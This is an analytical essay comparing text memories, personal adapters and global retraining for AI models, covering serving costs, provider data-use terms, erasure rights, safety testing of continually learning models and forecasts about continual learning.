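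Storing attention state for long makes little sense, because the provider can rebuild it from the text. Until the end of 2026, Google charges $0.50 per million tokens per hour to store cached context for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Keeping the nurse's 2,000 tokens cached all day would cost 2.4 cents. The cache would save about 0.14 cents per conversation compared with rereading the summary, so she would need to start 18 conversations a day to justify the storage cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, where storage costs $4.50 per million tokens per hour, she would need 60.

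### Why batching favours shared weights

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, measured how much time a chip saves by moving its weights once for a whole batch of requests. When the batch grew from 1 request to 32, the time to produce one token for every request rose only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, so the chip time per token fell from 11 milliseconds to 0.4. For longer texts, that time doubled from 17 to 34 milliseconds with the same increase in batch size, mainly because the chip has to read a separate attention state for each request.

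Private weights have the same drawback as private attention state. To produce one token for each of 32 users, the chips that run the 70-billion-weight model must read:

- 140 gigabytes of shared weights, whatever the memory design
- another 21 gigabytes if each user has a loaded 2,000-token summary
- another 13 gigabytes if each has an adapter instead
- 4,480 gigabytes in total if each has a full private copy of the model

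Full private copies of the model are not feasible for ordinary users. While the model is answering, an adapter takes up less chip memory than the summary, about as much as 1,260 tokens of context. Text takes fewer resources at every other stage, but adapters would not be much harder to run in an efficient system.

### Running many adapters together

Real systems took time to get near that ideal. The simplest method is to merge each adapter into its own copy of the base weights. Sheng and colleagues tested this with a seven-billion-weight model on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip handled 2.04 requests per second with five merged copies, and a hundred copies did not fit in its memory.

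S-LoRA used one base model and handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. It stores adapters and attention states in one pool of chip memory, divided into equal-sized pages, so an adapter can use space a finished conversation has just freed. It also uses the queue to fetch the next batch's adapters while the current batch is running.

A chip can process everybody's text against the shared weights in a single multiplication, but, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains, it can't include each user's adapter in that multiplication. Chen and colleagues solved this problem with Punica, which uses a program on the chip to gather each request's adapter and run all the small multiplications side by side. In batches of up to 32, requests for different adapters ran almost as fast as requests for the same one. Fetching an adapter from main memory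 took about 2 milliseconds, and the system did this during a generation step that took about 30 milliseconds. Punica served 12 times as many requests as 2023 systems that treated each adapted model separately.

Personal adapters would probably slow serving more than these results suggest. At any moment, most of the 2,000 adapters in Sheng and colleagues' test sat unused in main memory. As they added more, the number in use in each batch levelled off, and so did the slowdown. The test also sent far more requests to some adapters than to others. In a service where everyone has a personal adapter, almost every request in a batch would need a different one.

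*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to that case using vLLM, a widely used serving program. With the batch held at 256 requests, raising the number of different adapters in it from 8 to 128 increased the time per step from 22 to 49 milliseconds with one small model and from 36 to 80 with another. The time rose partly because vLLM reserved enough blocks of work for the entire batch for each adapter, so an adapter with ten requests got sixteen blocks when it needed only one. Fitting the blocks to the requests cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%.

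Li and colleagues' other remedy was to stop using the adapter partway through a reply and let the base model finish. On medical questions, one model could drop its adapter after a single step and lose only 0.63 percentage points of accuracy, though the loss was larger on mathematics and science questions. With both remedies, throughput rose up to threefold and accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average. Dropping the adapter early has a drawback for a nurse who values her AI's own habits, because the base model that everyone shares would write most of each reply.

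Other systems cut costs by arranging adapters better across machines. *LLMs in Cloud* describes compressing adapters in main memory and predicting which ones users will need. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that placing adapters according to their size and popularity can increase throughput by up to two times or reduce the number of chips needed by up to half. Such methods suit a company whose popular adapters serve thousands of people better than one where each adapter has a single user.

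### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching, which reuses attention state between requests that begin with the same text, greatly reduces the cost of loading text memories. Anthropic's *Pricing* charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to store text for five minutes and twice the ordinary price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the ordinary price on most models and less on recent ones. These are dollar prices per million tokens, with OpenAI's as of October 2026:

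| Model | Ordinary input | Cache write | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra (short context) | 10.00 | 12.50 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (short context) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 |

If the nurse sends ten messages in quick succession to Opus 5.5, each request includes her 2,000-token summary. Without caching, that costs 10 × 2,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = 8 cents. With caching, one write costs 1 cent and nine reads cost 0.04 cents each, for a total of about 1.4 cents. The five-minute cache saves money after one read and the one-hour cache after two.

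According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the ordinary input price fell from $10 for Fable 5.1 to $8 for Fable 5.2, and cached text on the new model costs a fortieth of the $8 price. Prices include a profit margin and can change for commercial reasons, so they are only a rough guide to costs. Still, at these prices it is cheap to keep a long memory in context during an active conversation.

The order of the text matters because the cache works only up to the first difference. A provider does best to put its own instructions first, since all users share them, then the user's memory, then the conversation. If the memory changes during a conversation, the model must reprocess everything after the changed line. Rewriting the summary overnight avoids this.

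### One user's bill for a year

To compare whole designs, suppose each user has two conversations a day with five requests in each. That comes to a million tokens a year, half of them written by the model. The provider runs the 70-billion-weight model and replaces it four times a year. Assume these costs:

- reading a million tokens: $0.25, or $0.025 from the cache
- generating a million tokens: $1
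- training on a million tokens: $0.75
- storing a gigabyte for a year: $0.25

The first two are guesses that fall between Anthropic's prices for Haiku and Sonnet. The third follows a rule of thumb in *Guardian Angels*, Gwern's proposal for personal models. Working backwards through a model to adjust its weights takes about twice as much computation as running it forwards. Training does both, so it costs about three times as much as reading, which only runs the model forwards.

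**Text summary.** Each night a small model reads the day's conversations and the old summary, 4,740 tokens in all, and writes a new 2,000-token summary. Haiku 5.5 costs $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.25 per million written when the work can wait, so the nightly summaries cost 27 cents a year. In each conversation, the main model reads the summary once in full and four times from the cache, which costs 0.07 cents, or 51 cents over 730 conversations.

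Training a **personal adapter** takes three passes over the year's million tokens and costs $2.25. Storage adds ten cents. If adapters double the cost of generating text, as they did in Li and colleagues' test, loading the adapter adds 50 cents. Each new base model requires retraining on the stored history, so four replacements cost 4 × $2.25 = $9.

**Global retraining.** Cursor retrains its shared model every few hours. At the two billion tokens per cycle assumed earlier, each cycle would cost $1,500, and a year of cycles would cost $2.6 million. Staff, tests, failed runs and idle chips would add far more, so we allow $100 million for everything. Repeating the year's training on four new base models would add about $10 million. The new weights are no larger than the old ones, so loading them costs nothing extra.

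| Cost per user, with a billion users | Text summary | Personal adapter | Global retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $0.27 | $2.25 | $0.10 |
| Storing | under $0.01 | $0.10 | under $0.01 |
| Loading | $0.51 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Redoing | $0 | $9.00 | $0.01 |
| Total | $0.78 | $11.85 | $0.11 |

The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but the adapter's disadvantage comes mostly from having to redo it for each new base model. Redoing makes up three quarters of the adapter's cost, and it grows with the length of the relationship. After three years, each new base would need training on three million tokens, and redoing would cost $27 a year, while the summary would still be 2,000 tokens. Even if the provider replaced its base model only once a year, a first-year adapter would cost $5.10, more than six times as much as the text summary.

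A provider can avoid that bill by ending the service. OpenAI keeps customers' fine-tuned models available only until it retires their base models, and it is winding down its fine-tuning platform, which is already closed to new customers. It gives no reason on its price list, so cost may not have been the deciding factor.

Writing text memories also costs money. OpenAI could offer dreaming, the background process behind ChatGPT's memories, to free users only after cutting its computation fivefold. It has not published the cost before or after the cut. In the model above, a fivefold increase in the writing cost would bring it to $1.35 per user and add $1.1 billion a year for a billion users. That difference is large enough to determine whether free users get a per-user lineage.

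### When global retraining is cheaper

Global retraining has an almost fixed cost, so it becomes cheaper per user as a service grows. With a bill of F dollars a year and an alternative that costs c dollars per user, retraining is cheaper once the number of users exceeds F / c. For the $110 million above, that means:

- about 9 million users, compared with personal adapters ($110 million / $11.85)
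- about 140 million users, compared with text summaries ($110 million / $0.78)

If the provider paid only for the training computation, about $13 million, the thresholds would fall to 1.1 million and 17 million.

A company with a million customers would spend $110 on each. Cursor's subscriptions started at $20 a month, or $240 a year, when it released Composer 2.5, so the expense would be heavy but perhaps bearable. Retraining a shared model needn't make it expensive to use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites an average of $0.44 per coding task for Composer 2.5 in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code running Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Most of that gap probably comes from Composer's narrow purpose and its use of only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token.

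Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that the fixed cost of retraining a model grows faster than its range of skills, because the more skills it has, the more each update puts at risk. Baseten expects thousands and eventually millions of specialised models to win, including models tuned to individual users. It sells infrastructure for running such models and offers no measurements of how the cost grows. The argument is plausible for a company with few users. At a billion users, though, a retraining bill ten times higher would still be only about $1.10 per user.

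Retraining can't replace the nurse's own notes, but a large provider can afford both a text summary and global retraining, which together cost 89 cents per user.

### Who would pay for personal weights

Private weights make the most sense for a customer with enough requests to fill a batch alone. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees who each send ten requests in an eight-hour day. That averages about 3.5 requests per second, and if each takes ten seconds to answer, about 35 are running at once. The firm could merge one adapter into its own copy of the model and keep the chips busy with no adapter overhead.

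Training on company documents would also cost little. Three passes over 100 million tokens cost $225. Repeating this for four new base models would bring the year's total to $1,125, or 11 cents per employee. Putting a 50,000-token handbook in every context would cost $4.56 per employee, even if the model always read it from the cache. The firm would still need searchable files for exact facts.

On cost alone, a personal adapter makes sense only for an individual with an unusually large memory. The cost of loading text rises in proportion to its length, and an adapter breaks even when every conversation would otherwise load about 45,000 tokens of notes. A novelist who wants all her drafts available in every conversation might reach that length, but the nurse would not.

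In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month in mid-2026, and he expects its first customers to be people such as chief executives and researchers. At that price, each customer could have a dedicated chip. The money would pay for a model that keeps training as it works, which is hard to batch because its weights keep changing. By his rule of thumb, running three such models to measure their disagreement would cost at least nine times as much as running one frozen model, although he gives the looser figure of more than six times.

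A model that costs $12,000 a year is about a thousand times as expensive as the simple adapter above, and serving a billion people would cost $12 trillion a year. But a consultant who earns $200 an hour would recover the $1,000 monthly cost if the model saved her five more hours a month than a chatbot with text memory. Gwern also wants each model to work around the clock, overseeing other agents. If it ran 32 copies of itself at once between updates, one person could fill a batch as the firm does.

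### If adapters became ten times cheaper

If every part of the adapter's cost fell tenfold, the total would drop from $11.85 to $1.19. Global retraining would still be cheapest and text second, at 78 cents. But the adapter would cost only about one and a half times as much as text, instead of fifteen times, and that difference is well within the error of these estimates. An adapter would break even with text at only 3,600 tokens of notes, and global retraining would need about 93 million users to undercut the adapter, instead of 9 million.

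Making adapters smaller would not achieve this, because almost all of the cost is training. *Scute* (2026) describes a system that held adapters for 1,024 customers on one chip, using types that take up a few megabytes each. LoRA needed 0.34 gigabytes to match the accuracy of one of these types. The system also sustained 1.5 times the request rate of the LoRA versions. But cutting only the storage and loading costs tenfold would leave the yearly bill at $11.31.

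Cheaper training would help much more. If writing and redoing cost a tenth as much and nothing else changed, the bill would be $1.73. A hypernetwork, which produces an adapter directly from examples of a user's writing, might save that much by replacing three training passes with one reading. The provider would have to train a new hypernetwork for each base model, but all its users would share that cost.

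General progress in AI may not close the cost gap between personal adapters and text summaries. Gwern cites an estimate that algorithms became about three times more efficient each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes roughly two years, but the same progress would also make text summaries cheaper to write and load. Closing the gap would require savings specific to adapters.

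## Privacy, safety testing, competition and published forecasts

A large provider could afford to retrain one model on everything its users say, because the cost per user would be small. But it may not have permission to use those conversations, and it might struggle to test each new version before release. A provider competing for customers can also attract them with a model that learns from all its users, and keep them with memories that other providers can't use.

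### Whose chats a provider may train on

Suppose the nurse has a personal ChatGPT account and uses another at work that her hospital pays for. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on conversations in personal accounts like hers, unless the user opts out. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations in business accounts, though an organisation can choose to share them. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes business customers' data as confidential and owned by the customer.

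Before Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, it trained only on chats from users who had allowed this in their settings (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). It now trains on users' chats unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says that existing users would see the choice in a pop-up window, and that after 8 October 2025 they would have to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not.

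| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Trains on chats if the user's setting allows it |
| Chats it may use despite an opt-out | Any chat on which the user sends feedback, such as a thumbs-up | Chats flagged for safety review, mainly to train safety models |
| Deleted chats | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Left out of future training |
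| Business accounts | No training by default | Outside the consumer terms |

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the exception for safety reviews. Google's consumer terms are similar. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a notice under which Google may train its models on people's Gemini activity unless they turn off the Keep Activity setting.

With these defaults, a model meant to learn from everyone would learn from the nurse's holiday plans and the student's essays but not from the hospital's rota. Yet the lessons that would most help a model do a job come from people at work. A provider could offer companies something in return for sharing their data, but a hospital with legal duties to its patients might refuse any offer. Programming is a partial exception because both companies apply their consumer terms to coding tools on personal plans,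 which lets a freelance developer's work enter the training data.

### Deleting a name from text and from weights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, with some exceptions. How easily a provider can do this depends on where it keeps the data. Suppose the nurse names a patient in a chat on her personal account, realises her mistake a month later and wants the name erased.

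If the name exists only in stored text, she can delete the chat and any memory that came from it. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already removed identifying details and separated the chats from her account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. If the provider has also trained an adapter on her chats, it can delete the adapter and train another on the remaining chats for a few dollars.

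Shared weights are much harder to correct. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that models don't store text as a database does, so there is no entry for the patient that anyone could delete. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* says that when a user turns off training, the company stops using her stored chats in future training runs, but the chats remain part of models already trained and any training already under way.

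In principle, a provider could restore the last weights saved before her chat and repeat the later training without it. If it updated the weights every five hours, as Cursor has done, a deletion request after 30 days would mean repeating 144 updates (30 × 24 / 5). It couldn't repeat them exactly, because people would have spent the month reacting to versions of the model that had learned from her chat.

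A provider that trains each major version from a fresh base model can honour deletion requests more easily. It can leave deleted chats out of the next version's data, and their direct influence ends when it retires the old version. This doesn't work if each version continues from the latest weights, because those weights were already trained on the deleted chats. The right to erasure therefore favours occasional retraining from a base model over continuous training, and it gives providers a strong reason to keep names and other particulars in text rather than in the model's weights.

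Before training, OpenAI also takes steps to reduce the personal information in its data, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. If these measures work, they make pooled memories less specific by design.

### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

Wilf-Townsend points out that many rules treat a model as a finished product that its maker can test before release. The EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, apply some requirements only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which serves as a rough measure of ability. This measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities after release.

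Audits can go out of date for the same reason. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, an audit measures how much a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. A pharmaceutical company or university laboratory then uses the model in a way that gradually increases that ability. Users might also unintentionally weaken a developer's safeguards. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as saying that students of machine learning learn to regard mixing training and testing as "almost a sin". A model that learns while people use it mixes the two, so its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

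*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a possible US law that would make testing of the most advanced models stricter. Amodei wants the law to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. He also wants it to slow the most advanced development, with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that government agencies or organisations they license would run the tests. The law would also block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

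According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. A model on a five-hour cycle would be updated 67 times in that period. The wait applies to Anthropic's own research, not to product updates, but any rule about new models has to define what counts as new. Counting every update would make a five-hour cycle impossible, while never counting small updates would mean a provider could turn one model into a very different one without a test. A regulator might require a new test whenever the accumulated change passed some limit, but someone would first have to decide how to measure that change.

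Text memory avoids most of this trouble because the weights in use are the ones the testers examined. Notes can still make a model behave badly, but testers can try the fixed model with many kinds of notes before release. Private adapters are harder to test, since a popular service could have hundreds of millions of them. Wilf-Townsend expects that regulators might want to examine individual users' versions or monitor them continuously, which could threaten users' privacy. Regulators might instead restrict how developers allow models to change.

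It is also unclear who should pay when a changed model causes harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's everyday use then makes it discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change unintentionally and knows far less about models than the developer.

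*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting responsibility divided according to fault, with no protection for a company merely because it obeyed the safety rules. In the insurance case, a court would need to know which version of the weights made each decision and whose use had changed that version to divide responsibility fairly. A provider that couldn't reconstruct this history would be safer keeping its weights fixed between releases.

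Rules about release have less effect on models that a company uses only internally. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a model that appeared more powerful than its best released one and had no plans to release it. A company could train such a model continually on its own staff's work without using customers' secrets. A global learner might therefore appear first inside an AI company, where it would learn from thousands of research agents instead of millions of customers. Amodei's speed limit and resident evaluators would matter most there.

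### What keeps customers from leaving

Private memory gives customers a reason to stay with a provider, because it improves the model only for the person who has spent months building that memory. Pooled training improves the model for every customer, including new ones.

Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on personal memory, predicts that private memory will become more valuable as good reasoning becomes abundant, because the best service will come from whoever has the richest and most current picture of each person. It also warns that the companies best placed to build this picture benefit most from making it hard to move to another service.

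Portability, the ability to take one's data elsewhere, weakens that hold. Anthropic's and Google's import tools already let users move text memories between chatbots. Stanford HAI notes that the GDPR and California's privacy law both include rights to portability, but the technology to make those rights useful doesn't yet exist at scale. It calls for a common format that separates what users have said about themselves from what a model has inferred. Each entry would show where it came from, and users could choose to share only part of their record.

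In one of its examples, a pupil named Alice switches from one maths program to another. She lets the new program read only her maths record, where she scores 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems. The new program starts from those scores and adds her later progress to the same record. If chatbots worked this way, several companies' models could read and write one person's memory, and that person's per-user lineage would no longer belong to any one company.

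Moving a memory to another AI service can also turn it into training data. According to ConductAtlas, Google's notice has since March 2026 allowed the company to train its models on memories and chats that users import from other AI services. A memory that OpenAI stored to serve one customer could then help improve Google's model for everyone.

Laws that require open access may leave some users without a product. The EU's Digital Markets Act makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to competitors. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that Apple won't bring its new Siri AI to Europe because it would have to give every rival agent the same access to data. He thinks Apple has obvious security reasons for refusing.

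Adapters would make it harder for customers to switch providers than text does, because a rival couldn't run them on its own model. Even if the nurse had a legal right to her adapter, she would do better to ask for the conversations it was trained on.

How much a provider gains from pooling depends on how much each extra conversation teaches its model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects diminishing returns. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less. He doubts the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed.

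Patel wouldn't be surprised if the benefit followed a power law in the number of agents. For example, if errors were proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the number of agents, going from a thousand agents to a million would halve the errors (1,000^−0.1 ≈ 0.50). A rival with a tenth as many agents as the leader would make about 26% more errors, a gap that a better training method might close. Private memory is harder for a rival to match, because no number of other people's chats would reveal what the nurse agreed with her manager last week.

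### Forecasts of when models will learn on the job

Published forecasts about continual learning address two questions: when models will learn well from their own work, and who will share what they learn. The best-known forecasts are about the first question and could come true under almost any of the memory designs.

Transformer collected several forecasts about continual learning in early 2026. Amodei had said there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected that simply scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was more doubtful and thought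 Google's Nested Learning probably just made models forget a little less.

In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI laboratories would release something they called continual learning within a year, but that learning at a human level could take another five to ten. He had heard a biologist say that part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do it would be easy. Patel objected that jobs are full of small tasks like this, which differ from one laboratory to the next, and that it isn't worth building a training system for each. He argued that people are valuable because they learn such tasks as they work.

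A reader commenting on Patel's essay argues that AI could shorten the wait by speeding up research, fitting five to fifteen years of progress into one to three. The reader describes how this happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which companies update their models monthly, then weekly, and partway through 2027 find a more human-like way for them to learn. Patel had found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve the problem.

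By November 2026 he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. One reason is that an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many well-defined problems with checkable results. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

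Patel still thinks that models learn poorly on the job. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said this limits their usefulness, giving the example that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now expects models skilled in a narrow kind of research to help develop the general abilities they lack. This is a reason to expect models that learn better on the job sooner, but it isn't evidence about whose memories they will share.

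Events in 2026 fit Patel's short-term prediction better than Douglas's. Cursor trained a specialised model on live use, and Google's sleep method helped research models absorb new material, but general chatbots still rely on stored text.

### Forecasts of who will share memories

Patel's 2025 essay also reports a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that agents with a common "cognitive core" do different jobs, each with the knowledge its own job requires. The agents would learn as they worked, and a "hive mind" model would then learn from all of them through batch distillation, which means training one model to reproduce what many others have learned.

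While deployed, the agents would be separate persisting processes. A global learner would then take in what they had learned, and the next agents would start from that learner. In Cursor's loop, by contrast, all the learning happens centrally. Distillation might avoid some of the damage caused by averaging the weights of separate specialists, because the central model would learn from their behaviour.

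The main obstacle to the hive mind may be getting customers' permission to train on their agents' work. An agent that had spent six months at a hospital would return with the hospital's secrets mixed into what it had learned, and under its business terms OpenAI wouldn't train on that work by default. An AI company's own research agents wouldn't face this obstacle, which is another reason to expect the first hive mind among them.

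The comment below Patel's essay suggests that a large collective of agents could also learn by noticing which skills it lacks, building training exercises for them and updating its own models. Each lesson might take a thousand times as much data as a person needs, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. The comment gives war as an exception, since nobody can send a thousand copies to fight in a thousand different wars.

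Some forecasters expect several layers of memory, with each project, team, division and role having its own store on top of a large shared base of skills and memories from training and less sensitive use. They think this would be the most competitive arrangement, and that once AI did most AI research, many models might synchronise every few weeks. Others think that people may build up layers of skills without producing a single model. One argument against merging everything is that progress may depend on selection among competing approaches, as in a market, and merging would leave fewer to select from.

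The layered forecast fits the products of 2026 best. Claude Code's instruction files and Copilot's memory already work in layers. The prediction that the common base would draw on less sensitive use also matches the data terms, which generally exclude business accounts from training by default. But not all products have layers yet. GitLab's *Memory and context injection*, a design for a software company's agents, proposes separate memory for a project, a group, an installation and an organisation, but is labelled "Not for now". General chatbots don't yet have rapid synchronisation either.

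Baseten bases its forecast of millions of specialised models partly on another of Millidge's ideas, that further training can disrupt the signals between parts of a network. Suppose one part sends signal X to mean "danger", and another part has learned to respond to X. If further training makes the first part send Y instead, the second no longer reacts. The brain is thought to solve this by holding its internal signals constant after childhood, which makes some later learning harder. A general model has far more such connections to keep consistent than one that handles only insurance claims.

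Baseten therefore expects specialised models to share no weights. A routing program would send each request to a suitable specialist, and the specialists would work together only by exchanging requests and answers. Baseten considers continual learning nearly solved for narrow tasks such as summarising documents, because a company can keep collecting examples and retraining. An AI employee is harder to train, since it may receive an instruction only once and have to follow it from then on.

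Some evidence from 2026 goes against this forecast. *AI #173* reports a test in which 12 US clinicians judged answers to medical questions without knowing which system had written them. General models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did better than two specialised medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. The test didn't include models that had kept learning from use, so it is stronger evidence against specialisation than against specialised continual learning. Cursor's narrow model was cheap and useful, but its data has since gone into larger general models too. Sequoia Capital calls Engram's plan to put each team's knowledge into model weights "contrarian", which suggests much of the industry expects something else.

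Other researchers expect models to learn through a mixture of methods, because changes to the weights, notes, tools and surrounding programs each suit a different kind of learning. They think some skills will require changes to the weights, because models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material in the context. This forecast has held up, since the industry already uses a mixture, but it is mainly about how models will learn. It doesn't settle how many users will share each memory, because a notes file or an adapter can serve one user or a whole company.

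Patel has also changed his emphasis on competition. In 2025 he expected no company to dominate the market after the first advance in continual learning, because rivals would work out the method and copy it. Earlier supposed advantages, such as data from chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition. In August 2026, introducing *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), he listed continual learning and the scarcity of computing power among the forces that would eventually push the industry towards centralisation. Even if two companies ended up serving nearly everyone, they could keep each user's memories separate. But a change to one company's default settings could then pool the conversations of hundreds of millions of people at once.
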